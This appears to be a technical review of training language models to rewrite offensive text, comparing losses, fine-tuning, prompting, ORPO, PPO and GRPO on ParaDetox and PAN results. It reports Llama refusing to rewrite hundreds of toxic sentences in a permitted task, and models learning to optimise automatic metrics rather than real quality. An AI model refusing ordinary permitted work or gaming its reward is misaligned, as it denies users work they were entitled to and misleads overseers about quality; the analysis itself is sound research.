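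### What the loss leaves out

The loss compares the model's predictions with one annotator's wording. "lol i'm just messing with ya!" would be as good a rewrite as the annotator's, but any probability the model gives to "messing" counts as an error when the target word is "playing". ParaDetox has more than one rewrite for many sentences, but each is a separate training pair with a single right answer.

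The loss, known as cross-entropy, also does not depend on how offensive a wrong word is. If the model gives "playing" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69 whether the other half goes to "messing" or to the original swear word. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022), a study of why language models repeat themselves, describes how cross-entropy treats tokens that do harm in a particular context the same as irrelevant ones.

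The derivative of the loss makes this exact. Let *z<sub>v</sub>* be the score that the model gives to token *v* before it converts the scores into probabilities. At position *t*,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial z_v} = p_\theta(v \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the annotator's token and 0 for all others. Training therefore lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. It lowers the score of a swear word with a probability of 0.5 quite a lot, but it would lower the score of "messing" just as much at the same probability.

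Developers could use unlikelihood training to penalise particular tokens, such as the offensive words in the input. This method, first proposed to reduce repetition, adds −log(1 − *p*) to the loss for each token that the model should avoid. But *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* warns that the token-by-token version can make irrelevant tokens more probable. A list of offensive words would also miss insults made of ordinary vocabulary.

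Finally, a model can predict most of a typical target by copying, because most of the words are already in the input. The ParaDetox sentences average 12.1 words, and Logacheva and colleagues counted only 1.36 changes per sentence, where a change can cover several neighbouring words. The next table shows the effect on the pair above, using invented probabilities and treating each word as one token.

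| Model | Probability of each shared word | Probability of "playing" | Loss | Its likeliest word after "just" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.02 | 4.2 | The swear word |
| Rewrites freely | 0.30 | 0.30 | 7.2 | A civil word |
| Well trained on such pairs | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.8 | "playing" |

The copying model has a lower loss than the free rewriter, although its output is still offensive. Further training should improve it, since nearly all of its remaining loss comes from one word. But annotators replace the same swear word in many ways, so the model may divide the probability of a civil word among several candidates. If it gives the swear word a probability of 0.30, "playing" 0.25, "messing" 0.25 and "joking" 0.20, a word sampled from these probabilities has a 70% chance of being civil, but a program that always picks the most likely word will still choose the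 swear word.

Overlap with the human wording is a poor guide to success for the same reason. Logacheva and colleagues report BLEU scores of 53.9 for unchanged copies, 61.2 for copies with the swear words deleted, and 64.5 for their trained BART. Deleting words from a list therefore achieves most of BART's gain over copying.

The starting model also affects how much offence is left after training. *Text Detoxification* fine-tuned T5 and BART on all the ParaDetox pairs. The classifier accepted 87% of BART's rewrites but only 63% of T5's. T5 gave no usable answer for 41 of the 671 test sentences, so the classifier must have rejected about 209 of its rewrites.

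### Fine-tuning and prompting on the same sentences

*Text Detoxification* also compared prompting with fine-tuning for two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts included five worked examples, while fine-tuning used the full set of ParaDetox pairs.

| Model | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.663 | 0.586 | 0.967 | 0.375 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.654 |
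| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.891 | 0.752 | 0.964 | 0.639 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.903 | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.669 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.872 | 0.867 | 0.891 | 0.664 |
| Human references | 0.955 | 0.773 | 0.882 | 0.654 |

Fine-tuning raised J by 0.279 for Llama and by 0.030 for Qwen. The BART detoxifier released by Logacheva and colleagues, a far smaller model, scored 0.678 on the same test, higher than both fine-tuned chat models. With 671 sentences, differences of one or two hundredths could easily be chance, so it is safest to treat the three fine-tuned models as equally good here. The test sentences resemble the training pairs, and a small model can evidently learn that kind of rewrite.

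Fine-tuning raised similarity and lowered fluency in both chat models. Imitating the ParaDetox workers should have this effect, because they edited lightly and their sentences were not always grammatical. The human references have a lower fluency score than any model in the table, so a drop in fluency after fine-tuning may only mean that the model has picked up the workers' informal style.

The prompt may also have lowered the similarity scores of both untrained models. Some of its five sample rewrites, such as the one about the Catholic Church, lose much of the original message, and a model that follows them will lose content as well.

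### How much of Llama's gain came from ending refusals

Llama refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences even with five examples, and 278 without any. *Text Detoxification* counts a refusal as a failed detoxification, so its J is 0. The similarity and fluency scores cover only the sentences that the model answered. This makes it possible to work out how good those answers were:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals | J, all sentences | J, answered sentences | STA, answered sentences |
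|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 278 | 0.302 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Prompted, five examples | 213 | 0.375 | 0.549 | 0.972 |
| Fine-tuned | None reported | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.861 |

If Llama had rewritten every sentence as well as it rewrote the 458 it didn't refuse, its J with five examples would have been 0.549. Ending the refusals therefore accounts for about 0.174 of the 0.279 gain, or about 62%. The true share may be lower, since the refused sentences were probably harsher than average and harder to rewrite.

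The remaining 0.105 came from keeping more of the meaning. When the prompted model answered, it rewrote heavily, with a similarity of 0.586, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned model. But the classifier still flagged 14% of the fine-tuned model's rewrites as offensive, compared with 3% of the prompted model's answers. Fine-tuning therefore made Llama's rewrites more faithful but somewhat less thorough, although the rise in STA from 0.663 to 0.861, taken alone, would suggest that it made the model better at removing offence.

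Ordinary fine-tuning can stop the model from refusing. Refusals usually open with words such as "I can't", whereas the training targets start directly with the rewritten sentence, so each pair makes the opening of a refusal slightly less probable. Once the model has started a rewrite, it tends to finish it.

Changing the model can solve the same problem without training. *Text Detoxification* reports no refusals for Qwen, which scored 0.639 with the same prompt. Switching from Llama to Qwen would have improved the score nearly as much as fine-tuning Llama did. Reinforcement learning later raised Llama's J further, to 0.696.

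### Other comparisons with prompting

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) also fine-tuned a model on ParaDetox with LoRA. It compared the result with two methods that don't change the weights: putting examples in the prompt, and shifting the model's internal activity with a vector calculated from a few pairs. The paper concludes that LoRA, the most resource-intensive option, did no better than lighter methods. However, the paper was promoting a light method of its own, which gave the researchers less reason to look for the best LoRA settings.

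Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024. Alimova and colleagues tested more recent models on the 600 Tatar sentences from PAN 2025, using prompts in English. An mT0 model that other researchers had already fine-tuned for detoxification scored 0.580, above GPT-5 Chat (0.539) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.562) but below DeepSeek V3.2 (0.604) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.636). Fine-tuning had no consistent advantage even in Tatar, which is hard for general-purpose models.

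Tatoxa scored 0.695, the best automatic result in the study. That score reflects candidate selection as well as training. The system generates 180 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the best combination of neutrality and similarity. It scores them with an XLM-R toxicity classifier and LaBSE, the same kinds of model that compute STA and SIM in the evaluation.

### Listing the toxic words in the instruction

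El Attar and colleagues changed the instruction instead of the training method. Their second template lists the offensive words in the comment, with an instruction to remove them and "keep the meaning and style similar to the original sentence". A program finds these words by checking the comment against a lexicon of 176,818 toxic expressions in 15 languages. It matches whole words in English, Spanish and German, word stems in Russian and Ukrainian, and strings of characters in Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words.

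The researchers tested two GPT models with prompts alone. They also fine-tuned mT5 and Aya-101 on 35,550 pairs in nine languages, training a separate version for each template. The scores are averages over all 15 languages, and ChrF measures fluency.

| Model | STA, plain | STA, with list | SIM, plain | SIM, with list | J, plain | J, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
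| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| mT5, fully fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Aya-101, fully fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Aya-101, LoRA | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

J rose for every model. For GPT-4.1-mini, though, the longer instruction mainly led to lighter editing, since SIM rose by 0.11 while STA fell by 0.08. The product of average SIM and STA was about 0.61 without the list and 0.63 with it, so the model was hardly better at removing offence while keeping the meaning. Most of the rise in J came from ChrF, which rewards staying close to the annotator's wording and increased from 0.50 to 0.63.

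Part of the fall in STA may be due to classifier error. El Attar and colleagues show several acceptable rewrites that scored close to zero. GPT-4.1-mini wrote "dmvs are unbelievable.", which matches the human reference except for the full stop, and got a J of 0.0006. Its similarity and overlap scores must be high, so the toxicity classifier almost certainly caused the low J. The classifier may be especially likely to make this mistake on rewrites that stay close to a rude original.

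The longer template adds both the list and a request to preserve meaning and style, and that request alone could make GPT-4.1-mini edit more cautiously. A third template with the request but no list would have separated the two effects. Translation could also matter, because the researchers used Google Translate to translate the instructions into each comment's language. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.03 in Ukrainian with the plain instruction and 0.51 with the longer one. A score near zero suggests that the model misunderstood the task or answered unsuitably, and it seems unlikely that the model scored so low only because it didn't know Ukrainian swear words.

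The fine-tuned models provide better evidence that the list itself helps. Because these models already learn from the training pairs how lightly to edit, the request to preserve meaning and style should add little. Alimova and colleagues' results suggest that fixed wording matters little after training. When they gave the fine-tuned mT0 its instruction in English, Tatar or Russian, J on the PAN sentences ranged only from 0.564 to 0.580.

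A word list helps most when the model doesn't already recognise the offensive words. In English, it raised J by 0.12 for mT5, but by only 0.01 for each GPT model and 0.01 or 0.02 for Aya-101. The two GPT models and Aya-101 probably recognise common English swear words without help. A few very frequent words account for most of the matches, so a short list may work nearly as well as a long one. A list doesn't help with insults such as "you are a waste of space", which contain no listed words.

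### mT5 and Aya-101

mT5 has learned from general text in many languages but not from instructions. Aya-101 is an mT5 model whose developers trained it further on instructions for many different tasks. El Attar and colleagues compared the two in order to measure what that earlier training adds.

After full fine-tuning on the same pairs with the plain instruction, Aya-101 scored 0.41 and mT5 scored 0.26. Listing the toxic words narrowed the gap to 0.09. The largest remaining difference was in removing offence, where Aya-101 scored 0.70 and mT5 scored 0.56. mT5 kept nearly as much of the original as Aya-101, which is consistent with copying too much.

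Earlier instruction training probably helps, but this comparison can't show by how much. mT5 comes in sizes from 0.3 to 13 billion parameters, and Aya-101 builds on the largest, so a smaller mT5 would be at a disadvantage because of its size. mT5 also had up to three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00003, while Aya-101 had up to five at 0.0002, so mT5 may have learned less from the pairs.

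Training only the LoRA matrices worked as well as training all of Aya-101's weights, with J scores of 0.45 and 0.44 when the instruction listed the toxic words. Both runs used the same learning rate, but full fine-tuning often needs a lower rate than LoRA, so a better-tuned full run might have scored higher. LoRA is still the sensible choice for most developers, since it takes less compute and showed no loss of quality here.

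### Training on many hate-speech tasks at once

Edman and colleagues tested whether broader training makes a better model. They combined 36 English datasets into one collection of instructions covering 61 tasks, including detoxification, deciding whether a text is hateful, naming the group it targets, marking its toxic words and writing a reply to it. Their main model, HIPPO, started from a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters.

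The researchers scored detoxification on 600 sentences obtained from the competition organisers, with the PAN 2025 version of J.

| Model | J |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted without examples | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on everything except ParaDetox | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on ParaDetox alone | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on everything (HIPPO) | 0.648 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on everything | 0.650 |
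| Phi-4-mini, trained on everything | 0.680 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on everything | 0.694 |
| Best published result | 0.742 |

Training on ParaDetox raised J substantially, from 0.480 to 0.652. Adding the other datasets did not raise it further. Combined training beat separate training on 14 of the 17 tests in the study, and detoxification was one of the three exceptions.

Training on the collection without ParaDetox left the model slightly worse at detoxification than it was before any training, even though the remaining data included thousands of examples of marking the toxic words in a sentence. Finding the offence and rewriting the sentence seem to be separate skills, at least for a model of this size. A developer who wants a detoxifier therefore needs examples of rewrites, and a large supply of labelled hate speech will not replace them.

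A larger model barely helped either. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised J by 0.002, while starting from Llama-3.2-3B instead of Qwen3-4B raised it by 0.046. That agrees with BART's good results in *Text Detoxification*. This kind of broad training does seem to require a minimum model size, because a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored only 0.103. BART is smaller still, but it had a single task to learn and a design suited to rewriting. Edman and colleagues did not report training the 0.6-billion model on ParaDetox alone, which would have shown whether the number of tasks was the problem.

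HIPPO also scored far above OpenAI's GPT5-mini, which reached only 0.353 when prompted without examples. This is weak evidence against prompting. In the English part of PAN 2025, which appears to be the same test, the older o3-mini scored 0.688 with a prompt, higher than HIPPO. Returning the input texts unchanged scored 0.353 there, the same as GPT5-mini, so something probably went wrong with the prompt or the handling of the answers. Edman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise their prompts.

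They conclude that one round of instruction tuning lets a modest model compete with systems built for a single task. Its average over the 17 tests supports this, at 70.3 points against 68.5 for the best published results. But in detoxification, HIPPO scores 0.094 below the best system, MetaDetox, which prompts the much larger DeepSeek. The organisers' own fine-tuned mT0 scored 0.727 in English, so a model trained on pairs can come much closer than HIPPO did. The choice of starting model and training data accounts for more of the gap than fine-tuning itself.

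## Training on preferences and rewards after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning only teaches a model to predict an annotator's wording. In a second stage, the model writes its own complete rewrites, a program scores each one on both how well it removes offence and how well it keeps the meaning, and training makes the high-scoring rewrites more probable. This stage needs toxic sentences but no human rewrites of them.

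Preference training uses the scores only to pick the better of two rewrites, and the model learns from that comparison, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score. Both approaches have improved results on automatic evaluations, but there is little evidence on whether people prefer the rewrites.

### Penalising the unchanged copy

In an earlier method, *COUNT*, Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues (2023) changed the loss to stop BART from copying its input, without using the model's own rewrites. Unlikelihood training can penalise the copy, but most of the copied words belong in a good rewrite, and the penalty discourages those words too.

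Their contrastive version compares *p*(*x*|*x*), the probability of returning the toxic sentence *x* unchanged, with the probability of the human rewrite *y\**:

$$\mathcal{L}_{COUNT} = -\log\frac{p(y^*\mid x)}{p(y^*\mid x)+p(x\mid x)}$$

Suppose the two sentences differ in one word, and the model gives the swear word a probability of 0.30 and the annotator's choice, "playing", a probability of 0.25. The probabilities of the shared words roughly cancel, so the loss is −log(0.25/0.55), or 0.79. If training changes the two probabilities to 0.10 and 0.40, the loss falls to 0.22. This term does not penalize "messing", an equally civil choice.

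Abdollah Pour and colleagues added each penalty to the ordinary loss and trained BART on two datasets:

| Loss | ParaDetox STA | ParaDetox SIM | ParaDetox J | APPDIA STA | APPDIA SIM | APPDIA J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| With unlikelihood | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| With COUNT | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

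COUNT removed more offence on both datasets but noticeably reduced similarity on APPDIA. The researchers consider that reduction reasonable because APPDIA's comments need heavier rewriting. They also found that the model sometimes removed offence by making the text vague. In one case it replaced a crude phrase for breasts with "they", which left the subject of the sentence unclear. The researchers doubt that automatic metrics would detect this problem. The training loss cannot detect it either, because its only example of a bad rewrite is a copy of the input.

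### The ORPO loss

Preference training lets developers choose other bad examples. Each training example contains a toxic sentence *x*, a preferred rewrite *y⁺* and a rejected rewrite *y⁻*. The rejected text is useful because ordinary fine-tuning does not directly penalise worse answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on only the preferred answers from a collection of conversations. The rejected answers also became more probable, sometimes more so than the preferred ones, because the model had learned to write this kind of dialogue.

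ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a comparison to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ORPO} = \mathcal{L}_{SFT}(y^+) - \gamma\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^+\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^-\mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the preferred rewrite. *P* is the geometric mean of the probabilities of a rewrite's tokens, which stops long rewrites from scoring low just because they are long. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *γ* sets the weight of the comparison.

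If *P* is 0.6 for the preferred rewrite and 0.5 for the rejected one, their odds are 1.5 and 1, and the comparison gives a loss of 0.51 before weighting. Changing the two values to 0.7 and 0.4 lowers the loss to 0.25. The adjustment is strongest when *P* is higher for the rejected rewrite, and weakens as *P* for the preferred one rises above it.

Some other preference methods, such as DPO, also need a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. ORPO does not, which saves memory.

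### Preferred and rejected rewrites for mT0-XL

In *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024) used ORPO for the second stage of training their competition model. They started with mT0-XL, a model with 3.7 billion parameters, and 34,400 human-written pairs, mostly in English and Russian. To cover the other languages, they translated the English pairs into eight languages with Google Translate.

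Translation often changed how offensive a sentence was. The team therefore kept a pair only if a classifier was at least 90% confident that the toxic sentence was still toxic and the other was still civil, and if the translations stayed close to the English in meaning. About a quarter of the translated pairs (40,500) passed. Amharic had the smallest share, with 1,323 out of 19,700.

After training the model for four passes through the combined data, the team had it write several rewrites of each toxic sentence in the competition's test set, using a search procedure that encouraged the rewrites to differ from each other. The team scored each rewrite by multiplying its LaBSE similarity to the original by the probability that it was civil, as estimated by an XLM-R classifier. The highest-scoring rewrite was labelled as preferred and the others as rejected.

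The four examples that Rykov and colleagues print show what this score can and cannot detect. In two of them, the preferred rewrite seems to be the right choice. One original ends by telling someone to give the name of a store "or f\*\*k off, liar". The preferred rewrite ends in "or go away", while the rejected one leaves out the ultimatum. In the other example, the preferred rewrite keeps the subject of the sentence, which the rejected one drops.

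The other two are doubtful. For "hopefully turks are not dumb enough to hand it to him", the preferred rewrite is "Turkish people are not naive enough to hand it to him." This turns a hope into a statement of fact, while the rejected rewrite keeps the hope but misspells "hopefully". In the last example, the preferred rewrite changes a man's name from Nat to Nate and calls him "just not good". The rejected rewrite keeps the name and calls him "just a bad person", which is closer to the original insult. ORPO training on such examples makes the model more likely to produce the less accurate rewrite.

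The team set the weight of the comparison to 0.1, so the ordinary loss is usually much larger than the weighted comparison. In the numerical example above, the ordinary loss would be 0.51 per token for the preferred rewrite, and the weighted comparison would be 0.05. The second stage was therefore mostly further fine-tuning on the model's own best-scoring rewrites, with a mild penalty for the others.

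ORPO raised average J from 0.515 to 0.523, with gains of 0.003 to 0.013 across all nine languages. One likely reason for the small gain is that the team's system also generated several candidates for each final answer and kept the one with the highest score. ORPO taught the model to prefer rewrites that this step would often have picked anyway. The choice of starting model mattered more. mT0-XXL, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.500 and Aya-101 scored 0.424, although the team trained only LoRA matrices for these two and all the weights of mT0-XL.

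Even the small gain may overstate the improvement. LaBSE and this XLM-R classifier were also the official measures of SIM and STA, so the preferences came directly from two of the three factors in J. The team also trained on the competition's toxic test sentences, though not on their human rewrites, so the result is weak evidence of how ORPO affects new sentences.

In the human evaluation, the final model came second overall and first in Ukrainian, where it scored 0.840 against 0.734 for the next team. The raters did not see the version without ORPO, so it is unknown whether the second stage contributed to these results.

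### A reward for civility alone

Another team at the same competition used reinforcement learning. Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on English and Russian pairs, then trained it further with a method called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The reward for a rewrite *y* was:

$$R(x,y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y\mid x)}$$

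Here *r* is the toxicity classifier's raw score for "non-toxic", which is positive for civil text and negative for offensive text. The second term lowers the reward when the current model, *π<sub>RL</sub>*, gives a rewrite a much higher probability than the fine-tuned model, *π<sub>SFT</sub>*, did.

The paper's introduction describes a reward based on similarity as well as toxicity, but this formula contains no measure of meaning. A cheerful sentence on another topic would get a high *r*. Only the second term discourages it, because the fine-tuned model would assign such an answer a low probability.

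Najafi and colleagues report that PPO improved both offence removal and similarity in English, so the model did not drift off topic. The competition's human raters gave its English rewrites 0.889, practically the same as the human references at 0.885. Rykov and colleagues' model scored lower with the raters, at 0.832, although it led on the automatic J by 0.602 to 0.504. These results are encouraging for reinforcement learning, but the raters judged only 100 sentences and did not compare the model with its fine-tuned version before PPO. Two prompted models did at least as well in English without any training.

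### Fine-tuning on a fifth of the pairs, then GRPO

*Text Detoxification* includes meaning preservation in its reward. It describes itself as the first use of reinforcement learning for this task, but Najafi and colleagues' system used it earlier. Its use of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) appears to be new.

The researchers first took a random fifth of the ParaDetox training data, 2,186 pairs, and removed pairs whose sentences had an embedding similarity below 0.5. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining 2,011. They kept this dataset small because they expected a model trained on too many fixed answers to produce less varied rewrites later.

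For the second stage, they used the toxic sentences from the whole training set, without the human rewrites. The model wrote four candidates for each sentence. Each candidate *y* received a reward:

$$R(x,y) = \lambda\cdot\mathrm{NonToxic}(y) + \mathrm{Sim}(x,y)$$

*NonToxic* is a BERT classifier's probability that the text is civil, and *Sim* is an embedding similarity like SIM. The constant *λ*, which was 5 in the final models, sets how much civility counts relative to meaning.

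GRPO then compares each reward with those of the other candidates for the same sentence. It subtracts the group's mean *μ* and divides by its standard deviation *s* to get the advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j-\mu}{s}$$

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO needs a second network to estimate the expected reward for each input. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it takes less computation. The researchers trained their models on a single graphics processor.

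### One group of four rewrites

Take the invented complaint "Your stupid bus was late again and I missed my damn exam." The scores below are also invented.

| Rewrite | NonToxic | Sim | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 5 | Advantage, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your bus was late again and I missed my exam." | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 5.55 | 0.63 |
| "Your stupid bus was late again and I missed my exam." | 0.23 | 0.95 | 1.18 | −1.39 | 2.10 | −1.73 |
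| "Public transport can be unreliable." | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.39 | −0.42 | 5.35 | 0.49 |
| "Your bus was late again." | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 5.52 | 0.61 |

With a *λ* of 1, the mean reward is 1.48 and the standard deviation is 0.215. The first rewrite has an advantage of (1.75 − 1.48)/0.215, or 1.25. Training makes it more probable, along with the last rewrite, which omits the missed exam. The rewrite that keeps "stupid" and the one that only makes a vague remark about public transport both become less probable.

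With a *λ* of 5, the vague remark has a positive advantage. It loses most of the complaint, but the reward for civility makes up for that when another candidate in the group is still rude. The faithful rewrite is now barely ahead of the one that leaves out the exam.

Multiplying the two scores would avoid this error. The products are 0.76, 0.22, 0.40 and 0.61, and their average is 0.50, so the vague remark scores below average. Rykov and colleagues ranked their candidates by such a product, and J is also a product.

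Dividing by the standard deviation can also make tiny differences between classifier scores affect training as much as the difference between a civil rewrite and a rude one. If four good rewrites receive rewards of 1.70, 1.71, 1.72 and 1.73, their advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34, nearly as wide a range as in the example with a *λ* of 1.

### How GRPO limits each change

The advantages enter a loss over all *k* candidates and their tokens:

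$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|y_j|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{j,t}A_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{j,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_j\big)-\beta\,(\rho_{j,t}-1-\log\rho_{j,t})\Big]$$

In the paper's notation, *ρ* is a token's current probability divided by its probability right after fine-tuning. For a candidate with a positive advantage, raising *ρ* lowers the loss only until *ρ* reaches 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.30 after fine-tuning, raising it above 0.36 does not lower the loss further. The last term is zero when *ρ* is 1 and grows as *ρ* moves away from 1 in either direction.

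These limits matter because the reward has no fluency term. Without them, the model could start producing ungrammatical text that scores highly on both scoring models.

Every token in a candidate gets the same advantage. For "Your bus was late again", training makes each word more probable and also makes the model more likely to stop before mentioning the exam. The model can learn that leaving out the exam was a mistake only by comparison with candidates that mention it.

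### Results on ParaDetox

The comparison in *Text Detoxification* is with the same two models after ordinary fine-tuning on all the training pairs:

| Model | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned on all pairs | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.654 |
| Llama, small fine-tuning stage and GRPO | 0.960 | 0.824 | 0.884 | 0.696 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on all pairs | 0.903 | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.669 |
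| Qwen, small fine-tuning stage and GRPO | 0.937 | 0.839 | 0.873 | 0.683 |

Llama removed much more offence and kept about as much of the meaning. The product of its average STA and SIM rose from 0.72 to 0.79. A drop in fluency offset part of that gain, which is unsurprising given the reward. Qwen improved less, and its gain of 0.013 in J could be due to chance.

Even with GRPO, Qwen only matches the older BART detoxifier's score of 0.678. Abdollah Pour and colleagues reported 0.74 for BART with COUNT, using the same test sentences and the same kinds of metrics. Their BART with the ordinary loss already scored 0.71, higher than in other papers, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable. Still, changing only the loss to COUNT raised their score by 0.03, and *Text Detoxification* does not include COUNT in its comparison.

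### What the ablation shows

The researchers also removed parts of the procedure from the Llama version:

| Llama version | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.990 | 0.302 |
| GRPO without fine-tuning | 0.781 | 0.702 | 0.969 | 0.527 |
| Fine-tuning on unfiltered pairs, then GRPO | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.872 | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered pairs, then GRPO | 0.960 | 0.824 | 0.884 | 0.696 |

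GRPO alone reached a J of only 0.527, so the pairs clearly helped. Part of the difference comes from refusals, which GRPO alone reduced from 278 sentences to 99. On the 572 sentences that the model answered, J works out at about 0.62.

The reward does little to discourage refusals. A polite refusal is civil, so with a *λ* of 5 it might earn 5.2 when a good rewrite earns 5.6. If all four candidates are refusals, the group contains no rewrite that training could make more probable. A short fine-tuning stage solves this. Qwen did not refuse before training, so GRPO alone might work much better on it, but the researchers ran this ablation only on Llama.

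The effect of filtering is less convincing. *Text Detoxification* reports a notable drop in similarity without the filter, but the two SIM scores, 0.8232 and 0.8239, differ by only 0.0007. Almost all of the 0.02 gain in J comes from offence removal and fluency, which a similarity filter does not directly target.

Results with other filter thresholds suggest that chance plays a large part. A threshold of 0.4 removed 92 pairs and gave a J of 0.645, while using no filter gave 0.676. The researchers blame the low score at 0.4 on poor pairs that passed the filter, but the unfiltered data contained those pairs and more. More likely, J varies by a few hundredths from one training run to the next.

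The ablation omits Llama after the small fine-tuning stage but before GRPO, so it doesn't directly measure how much GRPO added. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't isolate GRPO's effect either, because the ordinarily fine-tuned model also saw about five times as many pairs.

### The effect of λ

| λ | STA | SIM | STA × SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.929 | 0.845 | 0.785 | 0.855 | 0.672 |
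| 3 | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.792 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.960 | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.884 | 0.696 |
| 7 | 0.952 | 0.826 | 0.787 | 0.858 | 0.673 |

Raising *λ* from 1 to 5 removed more offence but lost some similarity. The product of the two scores hardly changed, so *λ* mostly trades one for the other. The higher J at *λ* = 5 comes from fluency, which the reward does not measure, and it is not obvious why fluency should peak there.

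The loss of meaning is smaller than the bus example might suggest, because most candidates are probably already civil after fine-tuning. When all four have close civility scores, similarity determines which gets the highest reward, even with a large *λ*. The penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model also helps limit this loss.

The main score of 0.696 is the highest in every comparison of settings. Changing *λ*, the filter threshold or the share of pairs used for fine-tuning gave scores from 0.645 to 0.685, with an average of 0.671. These scores are from the test set, so if the researchers used them to choose the final settings, 0.696 is somewhat too high. A developer who repeated the procedure would probably see a gain for Llama nearer 0.02 than 0.04.

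The researchers also found that using more than a fifth of the pairs for fine-tuning lowered J. They suggest that the model then gives four equally correct answers, so the advantages are zero and it learns nothing. That can happen when rewards are only right or wrong, but here they are graded, and four different sentences will almost never score exactly the same. Chance explains a difference of 0.02 at least as well.

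### Results on unfamiliar text

The gains were larger on text from outside ParaDetox. The researchers tested the models, without further training, on samples from the DetoxLLM collection and from another detoxification dataset on Hugging Face.

| Test text and model | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetoxLLM posts: Llama, fine-tuned | 0.645 | 0.785 | 0.914 | 0.445 |
| DetoxLLM posts: Llama, with GRPO | 0.710 | 0.833 | 0.883 | 0.513 |
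| DetoxLLM posts: Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.645 | 0.765 | 0.870 | 0.406 |
| DetoxLLM posts: Qwen, with GRPO | 0.739 | 0.796 | 0.903 | 0.519 |
| Hugging Face set: Llama, fine-tuned | 0.864 | 0.839 | 0.964 | 0.687 |
| Hugging Face set: Llama, with GRPO | 0.890 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 0.727 |
| Hugging Face set: Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.832 | 0.860 | 0.940 | 0.656 |
| Hugging Face set: Qwen, with GRPO | 0.912 | 0.841 | 0.940 | 0.714 |

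With GRPO, J rose in all four comparisons, by between 0.039 and 0.114. In three of them, the model with GRPO removed more offence and stayed closer to the original. This is the best evidence for the method, because the gains are consistent and most are larger than the variation between training runs on ParaDetox.

The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to GRPO. This is plausible, since the second stage rewards any civil and faithful rewrite, including ones that ParaDetox workers would not have written. But a model trained on fewer pairs may also pick up fewer of the workers' habits. The comparison lacks a version with fine-tuning alone, which would have shown how much this contributes.

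The classifier still labelled more than a quarter of the rewrites of DetoxLLM posts as offensive. The researchers say that web addresses, usernames and emojis remain difficult, as does implicit toxicity, such as an insult with no offensive words. The reward probably helps little with implicit toxicity, because if its classifier misses a veiled insult, keeping the insult is not penalised and raises the similarity score.

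### Optimising to the metric

A model trained on a score will learn whatever raises that score, including changes that people would not consider improvements. The risk is greatest when the same models supply both the training signal and the final evaluation, as they did for Rykov and colleagues. Their model led the automatic leaderboard at PAN 2024 but not the human one. Dementieva and colleagues suspected some overfitting to the metrics in that competition.

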